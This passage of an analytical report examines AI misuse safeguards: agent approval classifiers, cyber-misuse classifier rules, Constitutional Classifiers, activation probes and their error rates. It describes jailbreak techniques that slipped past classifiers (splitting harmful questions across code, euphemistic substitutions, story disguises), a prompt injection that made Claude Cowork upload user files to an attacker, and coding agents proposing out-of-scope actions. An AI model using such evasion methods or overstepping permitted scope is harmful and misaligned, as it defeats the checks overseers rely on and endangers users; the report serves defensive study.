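Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope (54%). Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's 93%. These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products broke limits that the classifiers had not been given in either the request or the tool results.

Yang and colleagues then added a statement of the permitted scope to each request, for example that the agent could delete only test files belonging to a named user. On the same actions, miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%, and the classifiers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action. Using a stronger model as the classifier did not reliably help. For a deployer, writing down what the agent may touch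 therefore seems more useful than buying a stronger classifier, although the study's scope statements came from the answer key and real ones will be less complete.

Some harmful effects are not visible in a command. In one test in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool. Auto mode allowed the command, which was exactly what the user had requested, but the tool also overwrote the project's source code. *Shall We Approve?* proposes running each command in a sandbox first, then judging a report of what changed. In its tests, this took about as long as judging the command alone and cost $0.019 per task instead of $0.017. This approach combines the two kinds of safeguard well, but a sandbox can only show effects that occur inside it, so it couldn't safely test an irreversible request to an outside service such as Railway.

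Auto mode also depends on the user being honest. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every call when the study's test instructions came from the user. This makes sense for a product meant to carry out the user's wishes, but it means that auto mode does not stop an intruder who wants an exploit. Anthropic says the classifier is designed never to approve a few actions, such as sending secrets outside, but the user can switch to another mode and run them there.

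### Whether a fallible filter is worth having

Willison, the best-known critic of relying on filters for security, writes that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade" because an attacker will look for the 1% that gets through. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than these figures.

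Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) noted that users got past the model's cyber restrictions almost immediately, although Anthropic says the jailbreaks reported by the end of June were minor.

Anthropic accepts that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It defends classifiers on the grounds that they make a successful jailbreak take a lot of effort, and that other layers limit the damage when one works. The effort matters most when an attacker needs a lot of help. Somebody who needs twenty answers to build a weapon has to get past the classifier twenty times, and each blocked attempt gives the provider another chance to notice the account. A universal jailbreak weakens this protection considerably, because one technique may then work for all twenty.

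Willison's objection is convincing for data theft, where one successful attack can be enough and the deployer can often block the route by which data would leave. A company that relies on a filter for this has chosen the weaker safeguard. The objection is much less convincing for chemical weapons and exploits, because no constraint can replace the classifier there. Removing a classifier that misses 1% of harmful requests would leave only the model's own training to stop the 99% it catches.

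A constraint can also fail to prevent harm, even when the software enforces it correctly. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could connect only to a list of approved internet domains, which included Anthropic's own file storage service. In January 2026, Willison reported that a security firm, Prompt Armor, had planted instructions containing an attacker's key to that service. The agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account without connecting to any domain outside the list.

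### The arithmetic of combined layers

How much a second safeguard adds depends on whether it fails on the same requests as the first.

Suppose that 1,000 harmful requests reach two safeguards, each of which misses 10% on its own. The first lets 100 requests through. If the errors are independent, the second misses 10 of those 100, which gives the one in a hundred mentioned earlier. But if the second misses half of what the first missed, 50 get through, or 5%. In general:

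share that gets past both = miss rate of the first × miss rate of the second on requests that the first missed

The second safeguard still misses only 10% of all harmful requests in both examples, so a provider cannot determine from its overall miss rate how much protection it adds. The provider has to test the safeguards together.

In the study of paid testers, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If human errors had been independent of the classifier's, people would have rejected about 16 of those 116, but Anthropic reports that they rejected only 6. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have reduced the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%, and would have added many prompts.

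False alarms also add up when either of two safeguards can block a request. If each wrongly blocks a different 1% of harmless requests, together they block 2%. Requiring both to flag a request reduces false alarms but increases misses. This is why, with auto mode's two stages, false alarms fell from 8.5% to 0.4% while misses on real actions rose from 6.6% to 17%.

A constraint often works well alongside a classifier because it doesn't depend on wording. A convincing story on a web page may deceive a classifier, but an attacker would need a separate flaw to get past a list of permitted addresses. In the chemical weapon example, refusal training and classifiers both depend on wording, so a provider should assume a combined failure rate closer to 5% than to 1% until it has tested them together.

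## Writing the rules for a cyber-misuse classifier

Developers have to decide which requests a classifier should catch before they can train it or measure its miss rate. A classifier learns from examples with labels such as "block" and "allow", and whoever attaches the labels needs a written policy to apply. If the policy is vague about exploits, two similar requests may get opposite labels, and the classifier will learn an inconsistent rule.

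Anthropic's biology classifier shows how much the written rules matter. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and described the harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and outside experts for comments, developed new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The new rules let Fable 5 answer everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, while virology and toxicology research stayed blocked. The better training data probably helped too, so the drop is not due to the new rules alone.

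### Anthropic's four categories

In July 2026, Anthropic published the rules for Fable 5's cyber classifiers, which sort requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited use** | Writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay; hiding an attack from antivirus software; moving stolen data out of its owner's control | Block all of it | It helps attackers far more than defenders, and the potential harm is high |
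| **High-risk dual use** | Developing exploits; penetration testing; breaking out of a sandbox-like virtual machine | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users | Security professionals do this work every day, but it imitates an attack |
| **Low-risk dual use** | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin | People use it more for defence than for attack |
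| **Benign use** | Fixing known flaws; analysing logs; taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow it, and treat any block as a likely false positive | It improves security with little or no chance of abuse |

The rules depend mainly on whether an activity helps attackers more than defenders. New ransomware is useful to criminals and almost useless to defenders, while a repaired line of code helps defenders and gives criminals almost nothing. The exploit for the login service falls between them because the developer and the intruder both need it. These are judgments about typical use, and reasonable people could place some activities differently.

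The rules classify activity by purpose as well as technique. Testing a power plant's control system is high-risk dual use, but using that system to disrupt the power supply is prohibited. The rules also exclude certain related subjects, some of which other classifiers cover. For example, a fake email that delivers malware is prohibited, but a scam email without malware is outside these classifiers' scope.

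A provider can treat the same categories differently on different models. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* lists only prohibited use and high-risk dual use as blocked on those less capable models. A request to find simple flaws might therefore trigger a fallback on Fable 5 but go through on Opus.

### Evading defences and analysing malware

Defence evasion means getting past the software that detects attacks, for instance by disguising a program so that antivirus software doesn't recognise it. Security teams do this to their own systems to check whether their detectors work. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use evasion, but prohibits it because the potential harm is high and attackers often use it.

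That reasoning is weaker than the asymmetry argument. Exploits are also common in real attacks and useful to defenders, yet Anthropic puts them one category lower. Its page for Opus and Sonnet describes prohibited activities as having "little to no legitimate defensive application", which fits ransomware much better than evasion. The placement mattered because verified users could apply for access to high-risk dual use but not to prohibited use.

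Anthropic lists malware reverse engineering and incident response (investigating and containing an attack) as benign. But Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO in June 2026 that routine incident response, detection and basic forensic tasks had triggered fallbacks on Fable 5. Lee's report came before Anthropic published its list, so the rules may have changed in between. The rules may also have already allowed this work, and the classifier had learned them badly.

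Malware analysis is easy to misjudge because the exchange contains malicious code whether the user is studying it or wrote it. The rules also prohibit debugging malware, so an analyst who repairs a damaged sample to run it in a sandbox is arguably doing both benign analysis and prohibited debugging.

By October, Anthropic listed malware analysis and incident response among the uses of its lowest access tier for verified users. That programme covers other Claude models, not Fable 5, so the two documents don't strictly conflict. Still, the listing suggests that unverified users should expect some blocks on work that Anthropic calls benign.

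### Finding flaws that other models can't

The rule on finding vulnerabilities depends on uplift, meaning the help a model gives beyond what a person could get elsewhere. Fable 5's classifiers should block a search for vulnerabilities only when it would reveal flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. Anthropic classes these searches as high-risk, and searches for flaws those models can easily find as low-risk.

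The reasoning is that defenders generally gain more than attackers from learning about a flaw, if whoever finds it reports it responsibly. If attackers could find the same flaw with another model, blocking Fable 5 would take a tool away from defenders and barely slow the attackers. If only Fable 5 could find it, a jailbreak would let attackers find a flaw they otherwise couldn't.

This aim is sensible, but the rule is difficult to apply. A request to check a file for flaws reads the same whether the flaws are obvious or subtle, and nobody knows which until the search is over. Anthropic describes the blocked group as very complex flaws that usually only top experts can find. A classifier could apply that description more easily to the model's answer than to the user's request.

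Anthropic went beyond the rule in an early public test of it. In June 2026, Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Finding these flaws was therefore low-risk by the uplift standard, but Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the behaviour. That classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The US government had placed export controls on the model after learning of the Amazon report, so Anthropic had strong reasons to act regardless of uplift.

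### Why the uplift line moves

The same request can move from one category to another as a vulnerability becomes widely known. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A model that could find Log4Shell just before it became public in December 2021 would have given an attacker a lot of uplift. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so a model that finds it today gives an attacker no uplift.

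Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a good guide to how fast this baseline moves, because an attacker can remove the safeguards and use whatever ability the model has. On October 16, 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings, that these models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capability. The best of them was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

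Flaws that only Fable 5 could find at its launch in June 2026 would be within reach of an open-weight model by about December or January if that gap applied to every skill. This is only a rough guide, because skills don't advance evenly. The baseline could also move sooner, because any widely available model counts under the rule, including competitors' closed models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar delay using different tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Because Epoch AI used a different measure and a later model, its slightly longer estimate doesn't show that the gap has since widened.

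Rules on finding software flaws may change faster than rules on exploiting them. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* repeats Anthropic's launch results on CyberGym, a test that uses known vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, while Fable 5, the same model with its safeguards on, scored zero. Two months later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The two companies may have run the test differently, and rediscovering known flaws is easier than finding new ones. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported that Z.ai acknowledged GLM-5.3 was better at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation.

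The ability to write exploits is becoming more widely available too. On October 29, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release. This supports Anthropic's concern that attackers can build exploits from public patches, which is one of its reasons for blocking automatic exploit generation. But it weakens the case for that block, because an attacker with $1,000 no longer needs Fable 5 to do this.

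The rules also need to define "widely available". When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it gave access only to selected security partners, so the model was of little use to attackers until its weights were public. A provider that relaxed its rules on the day of the announcement would have relaxed them too early.

The rule therefore requires somebody to keep checking what other models can do, changing the labels and retraining the classifier. Otherwise the classifier will keep blocking searches that no longer provide any uplift. Providers may also use each other's releases to justify loosening their own rules, so that the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. I would still keep the uplift test for finding flaws, because a block that attackers can easily avoid mostly harms defenders.

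### OpenAI's line

OpenAI divides cyber work by the task, the setting and the user's level of access. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a working exploit and instructions for a published flaw in React Server Components, software for building websites. For an ordinary user, the system flags the request, or the model declines and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a site runs an affected version. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

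The user then asks to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 declines, even for the verified defender, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for specialised work, carries out the request. OpenAI separates writing an exploit for a controlled test from using it on a live system. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 classify both as high-risk dual use.

OpenAI's distinction is useful because an attack on a live system can cause immediate harm. But a dishonest user can run the finished exploit elsewhere, so checking who receives it matters more than refusing to run it.

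The two companies have similar rules for ordinary users. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the general release of GPT-6 Astra allows secure code review and patching but refuses to create exploits that demonstrate a flaw. The companies differ more on malware analysis: Anthropic calls it benign on Fable 5, while OpenAI's May post lists it among the tasks for which verified defenders get fewer refusals, which implies that other users get more.

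According to *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI also trains the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

### What the usage policies allow

A usage policy states what customers may do with a product. The provider can enforce it afterwards by investigating or closing an account, so the policy can depend on facts that aren't in the conversation. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids finding or exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorization, but explicitly permits lawful security research on systems that the user owns or operates. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* similarly counts dual-use work as abuse when somebody does it with malicious intent or without proper authorization.

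A classifier cannot check authorization, so its rules have to be stricter in some places than the policy it enforces. A developer published a complaint about this gap a week after Anthropic's current policy took effect on November 12, 2026. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) recounts how the developer asked Claude Code to look for simple flaws in their own project. Claude found one that took a single line to fix, and then the cyber safeguards stopped the work. The developer finished with GLM-5.3. This is one person's account and doesn't identify the Claude model involved, but *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) also reports that many defenders face high refusal rates across the leading models.

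Under Anthropic's policy, a block does not by itself indicate a violation, and OpenAI tells its users the same. Error messages have not always made this clear. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, quotes the words "appears to violate our Usage Policy" from a Claude Code error message about a blocked request. Anthropic approved Helton for dual-use security work a few days after he applied.

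The classifier may also let through requests that the usage policy prohibits. For example, looking for easy flaws in another company's system without permission breaks the policy, but the classifier may treat the request as low-risk.

### Sorting five requests

The table applies Anthropic's published rules to five invented requests. The second is the exploit from the login example.

| Request | Classifier rules for Fable 5 | Usage policy | Missing fact that matters most |
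|---|---|---|---|
| "Find the flaws in our login code" | Low-risk dual use: probably allow | Allows it if the owner has agreed | Whether other models could find the flaw. If not, the request becomes high-risk |
| "Write a script that logs in without a password, to prove the flaw is real" | High-risk dual use: block | Allows it on the developer's own service | Who owns the service. This settles the usage policy, but the classifier should block the request either way |
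| "Take this malicious program apart and explain what it does" | Benign use: allow | Allows it | Whether the user wants to get the malware working. If so, the request becomes prohibited |
| "Change our test program so that antivirus software misses it" | Prohibited use: block | Allows it in an authorized test | Whether the test is authorized. This settles the usage policy, but not the classifier's decision |
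| "List the services that this company exposes to the internet" | Low-risk dual use: often allow | Probably allows it | What the user plans to do next. A plan to break in would make this part of an attack |

The developer's job spans three categories, because finding the flaw is low-risk, proving it with an exploit is high-risk and fixing it is benign. OpenAI advises users whose permitted requests get blocked to ask for a defensive result and leave out exploit details they don't need. The developer could follow that advice by asking for a repair and a test to check that the new code treats a username as plain text. This would fix the login service without producing an exploit, but it wouldn't show whether anyone could have used the old flaw to break in.

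## Training the classifier and running it on live traffic

Training a classifier to follow rules like Anthropic's four categories takes a large number of labelled exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) showed how Anthropic could generate most of them artificially from the written rules. Anthropic modelled Fable 5's cyber safeguards on this work. However, the most detailed public figures concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and providers have disclosed much less about cyber classifiers.

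### From written rules to training examples

The method starts with a constitution that lists both restricted and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes buying, purifying and mass-producing controlled chemicals. The permitted list includes school chemistry and the properties of household products. Sharma and colleagues turned the rules into a classifier in five steps:

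1. A model without refusal training writes requests covering every category in the rules, then writes harmful and harmless responses to them. Another model removes any refusals.
2. Language models and other programs vary the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or wrapping them in known jailbreaks. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too.
3. The model without refusal training reads descriptions of jailbreak techniques and invents new attacks, some of them very long or spread over several messages. This is called automated red teaming.
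4. The developers add a pool of harmless text. Anthropic collected its pool from contractors and did not use customers' conversations.
5. The developers fine-tune a language model on all of this, meaning that they train an existing model further for one job.

The permitted list matters as much as the restricted one, because a classifier trained on too little harmless chemistry may flag any mention of chemicals. To reduce false positives, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded their permitted list, and Anthropic later did the same with Fable 5's biology rules. A cyber classifier's permitted list would need to describe work such as log analysis and patching in similar detail.

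Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of variation generally improved detection. The team also tested the classifiers on artificial jailbreaks that used techniques missing from the training data. The guarded model refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. This suggests that the classifiers did more than memorize known techniques, though the same team designed both the training data and the test.

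### Scoring a response as it appears

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. These tokens are unrelated to the access tokens described earlier. Chat products usually show the text as the model writes it, so a classifier that waited for the complete response would either delay it or act too late.

The 2025 system therefore had two classifiers. One checked the prompt, and the other scored the response after every token and stopped it if the score passed the threshold. At each point, this output classifier estimated whether the complete response would be harmful, based only on the part written so far. Its training minimised the following quantity, called the loss:

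loss = λ × next-token loss + sum over all tokens of cross-entropy(label, score at that token)

The cross-entropy penalty is small when the score is close to the correct label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and large when it is close to the wrong label. The next-token loss, the standard penalty for predicting text badly, keeps the classifier from drifting too far from ordinary language modelling, and λ sets how much this loss counts.

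During training, the score in this formula gradually shifted from the classifier's estimate at that token to its highest estimate so far. The highest estimate matches how the system works in practice, because the system cannot undo a decision to stop a response. But using it from the start could have made training unstable, since only the highest-scoring token would have influenced what the classifier learned.

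In a test on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, these classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. This was a large improvement on an earlier prototype, which was designed mainly for robustness and refused about 44% of traffic. The classifiers still added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

### Judging the response together with the prompt

Attackers found ways to exploit the fact that the two classifiers worked separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who split a harmful question across several functions in some code and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that its response looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the prompt.

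Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt, then scores the response in the context of that prompt. In the login example, a response might include "put the blue phrase in the first box", which means nothing on its own but is an attack instruction if the prompt defined "the blue phrase" as part of a database command.

The exchange classifier needed no special training because the existing input classifier could already do the job. The exchange classifier more than halved the rate at which human testers found serious jailbreaks, but it cost about 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers because a larger model now had to process every response.

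### Escalating only suspicious exchanges

To reduce the compute required, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and escalated about 10% of traffic.

Suppose the larger classifier uses 3 units of compute per exchange and the small one uses 1. Checking 100 exchanges with the larger classifier alone uses 300 units. The cascade uses 100 units for the small classifier and 30 for the ten exchanges escalated to the larger one, or 130 in total. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share in the paper, so further savings had to come mainly from reducing the compute used by the first check.

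As with auto mode's two stages, the second check can clear the first one's false alarms but cannot catch attacks that the first one misses. The team therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal testing.

### The linear probe

A linear probe makes the first check almost free by reusing work the guarded model has already done. As the model processes each token, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to choose the next token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

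probability of harm at token t = σ(w · a<sub>t</sub> + b)

Here a<sub>t</sub> is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The sum inside the brackets is called a logit, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, and a strongly negative logit becomes close to 0. The probe uses activations from every layer of the model, which worked better in Anthropic's tests than using fewer layers.

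Cunningham and colleagues illustrate how much computation a probe saves using Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, earlier Anthropic work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the guarded model's size.

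#### Smoothing

One alarming word can produce a high logit in a harmless conversation. During training, Anthropic averages the logits over 16 consecutive tokens, so a high score requires sustained evidence. Much shorter and much longer windows worked less well. In live use, the system instead uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

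#### Why a harmless opening needs a special loss

The training labels cover whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token. Two conversations might begin with the same harmless question about how a login page checks passwords. One continues with a bug fix and is labelled "harmless", while the other continues with an attack on someone else's site and is labelled "harmful".

If every token counted equally, the first conversation would push the probe's score for the shared opening towards 0, and the second would push it towards 1. The best compromise would be 0.5, so the probe would treat an ordinary question about passwords as having an even chance of being harmful.

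Anthropic avoids this with a softmax-weighted loss, in which tokens with high scores count for more:

weight of token t = exp(z<sub>t</sub> / τ) ÷ sum of exp(z<sub>s</sub> / τ) over all tokens s

loss = sum over all tokens of weight × cross-entropy(label, σ(z<sub>t</sub>))

Here z<sub>t</sub> is the smoothed logit at token t. The temperature, τ, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores, and Anthropic set it to 1. In an invented exchange with three scored positions and smoothed logits of −4, −4 and 3, the last position gets 99.8% of the weight.

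| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, so the low scores on the opening and the high score at the end are right | 2.7 | 0.06 |
| Harmless, so the high score at the end is a false alarm | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Equal weights heavily penalise the probe for correctly scoring the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless. Softmax weighting almost removes that penalty and triples the penalty for a false alarm. The heavier penalty makes sense when the system checks a response as it appears, because a single flag blocks the rest of the response. In Anthropic's tests, smoothing and softmax weighting each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both worked best.

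### Combining the probe and the classifier

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe's opinion still counts after that:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

If the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2 and the classifier gives it −4, the final logit is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, or a score of about 0.33. The classifier's negative logit has outweighed the probe's positive one. If the probe's logit were 4 instead, the final logit would be 0.4, or a score of about 0.6.

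Combining the probe with an external classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and the small external classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than the two external classifiers did together. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers, which is a good reason not to let it refuse requests by itself.

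Anthropic tested the final system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means that the system records its decisions without enforcing them. At the rates Anthropic reported, 10,000 exchanges would go through the cascade as follows:

- The probe scores all 10,000 and lets about 9,450 through.
- About 550 go to the larger classifier.
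- The combined score clears about 545 of those.
- The system refuses about 5.

It is unclear how many of the 5 refusals would be mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that were refused, and some of those refused queries may have been harmful.

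### What the redesign saved

Cunningham and colleagues compare the four designs.

| System | Computation, relative to the separate classifiers | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of a small and a larger classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% |

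The 3.5% is a share of the computation the old classifiers used. According to Anthropic, the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation Claude Opus 4.0 uses on its traffic. Part of the saving comes from a newer, more efficient version of the larger classifier, which cut computation by a factor of three between the second and third rows. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

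The final system refuses slightly more traffic than the cascade without a probe. That seems a reasonable trade-off for using one-eighth of the computation, especially as human testers also found serious jailbreaks less often.

#### Two refusal rates for the old design

The table gives 0.073% for the old design, but Sharma and colleagues reported an increase of 0.38 percentage points, about five times as much. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because a sample of 5,000 conversations would contain about 4 refusals at 0.073%, while their 2025 figure implies about 19 extra ones.

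The figures come from different systems and different tests. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design and measured refusals during its first week on production traffic. They also appear to have counted individual queries, while the earlier team counted conversations. A conversation can contain several queries, so it has more chances to trigger a refusal.

The thresholds probably explain more of the difference. Both teams set them using WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The 2025 team allowed the system to flag up to 5% of single-message conversations, while the 2026 team aimed for a refusal rate of 0.1%.

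Narrower rules cannot explain the lower figure, because the rebuilt system covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the 0.38 points came from rules on chemical weapons alone. When Sharma and colleagues used similarly broad rules with their improved method, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%.

The apparent improvement depends greatly on the baseline. Anthropic announced an 87% drop in the refusal rate, which matches a fall from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop relative to the rebuilt system is about 32%. The second comparison is fairer because Cunningham and colleagues built and measured both systems under more similar conditions.

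### What is public about cyber classifiers

#### Fable 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 confirms that the cyber safeguards use the same two stages. A probe screens all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a trained classifier. The combined result from the probe and classifier determines whether the system blocks the exchange.

Anthropic trained the classifiers on exchanges that broke its cyber rules, which it altered to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then repeatedly added attacks from automated red teaming. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because these make large-scale abuse possible. The company says it put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner, which helps explain the many complaints about blocked defensive work.

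The system card reports a test on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which an agent tries to exploit known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. This is strong evidence that the safeguards detect undisguised exploit development, but the agent may already have learned a good deal about the flaw by the time an attempt is flagged.

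A high detection rate on exploits also doesn't measure how often the safeguards block harmless work. The system card doesn't give cybersecurity equivalents of the figures in the table above, so there is no good basis for assuming that the 0.05% refusal rate applies there.

#### Gemini and very long prompts

Google DeepMind has published more about errors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the prompt, so they would not catch an exploit that appears only in the response. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini products.

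The main difficulty was the length of the prompts. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks hidden among whole code repositories. The comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model that had instructions to detect attacks but no special training for the task.

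| Test | Linear probe, average of all tokens | Linear probe, highest running average | Probe Google selected | Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Long harmless coding prompts flagged | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 16.8% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
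| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 14.2% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Averaging over the whole prompt fails because a short attack barely changes the average of several hundred thousand tokens. Taking the highest running average solves that problem but creates many false alarms, because a long prompt has many chances to produce a high score. The selected probe takes a weighted average over each ten-token window and uses the highest. The weights depend on the activations, so more informative tokens can count for more.

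Anthropic's probe also uses a running average, but it is trained differently, so these results don't measure its performance. They show that a probe can perform well on short prompts and fail almost completely on long ones. This is a particular risk for cyber classifiers, because coding agents routinely read large amounts of code. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

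The last row shows that Google's selected probe missed twice as many disguised attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. This weakens Anthropic's claim for probes, that a model's activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. Better training might narrow the gap, but using activations doesn't by itself make a classifier robust.

Google's cascade differs slightly from Anthropic's. The probe allows prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the uncertain ones in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide.

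#### Reflection AI's probe for agents

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of a cyber classifier for agents. The team built the classifier, a probe with about 350,000 parameters, at Reflection AI to guard the company's Beam model. The probe updates a memory at every token, so its score can depend on what happened earlier in a session.

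To address the harmless-opening problem, the team used a language model to divide each session into chunks, such as one request or one action, and label each chunk separately. The training set contained just over a million labelled chunks. In matched tests, probes trained on chunk labels were much better at locating the harmful part of a session than probes trained on one label per session, but slightly worse at determining whether a session contained any harm. A provider that only wants to close abusive accounts might therefore prefer session labels, while one that wants to stop a particular action needs chunk labels.

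With a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in new sessions. The best of three general-purpose models given the policy as instructions caught 72.7%. The probe flagged 0.56% of a separate set of 3,217 harmless coding sessions.

The 93.1% probably overstates how well the probe handles dual-use requests. The labelling model left a chunk unlabelled when it could not reach a consistent answer, and the team excluded those chunks from both training and testing. The excluded chunks probably include many of the borderline cases that cause the most trouble in cybersecurity. The same process labelled both the training and test data, so the probe may have scored well partly by learning that process's mistakes.

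Reflection AI's policy also differs from Anthropic's. It treats penetration testing as harmful only when the purpose is malicious, whereas Fable 5's rules block it regardless of purpose. A classifier that applied one company's policy perfectly would therefore make many errors by the other's standard.

The probe did better on artificial test sessions than on real ones. With a stricter threshold, meant to flag at most 1% of harmless sessions, it detected 92.1% of harmful artificial sessions but only 72.7% of harmful sessions from actual deployments. Other classifiers trained mainly on synthetic data, including Anthropic's, may also do worse on real traffic.

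#### OpenAI

Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI safeguard that also works in two stages. A fast filter identifies the topic, and a monitor that uses more compute examines exchanges on dangerous topics. The description they quote is about biology, so OpenAI's cyber safeguards may work differently.

A topic filter would probably save less compute in cybersecurity than in biology. Most conversations have nothing to do with biology, but security comes up constantly in ordinary programming, so the filter would escalate much of a coding agent's work. Anthropic's probe checks for signs of harm instead. These are harder to learn to detect, but the probe should escalate less.

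OpenAI also trains classifiers that read activations. According to SecurityWeek, the company runs them on every token its models produce on its internal research systems, and automated investigators examine anything unusual. This monitoring is meant to catch models that steal data or evade safeguards, so it is closer to the containment measures described earlier than to a filter on customers' requests.

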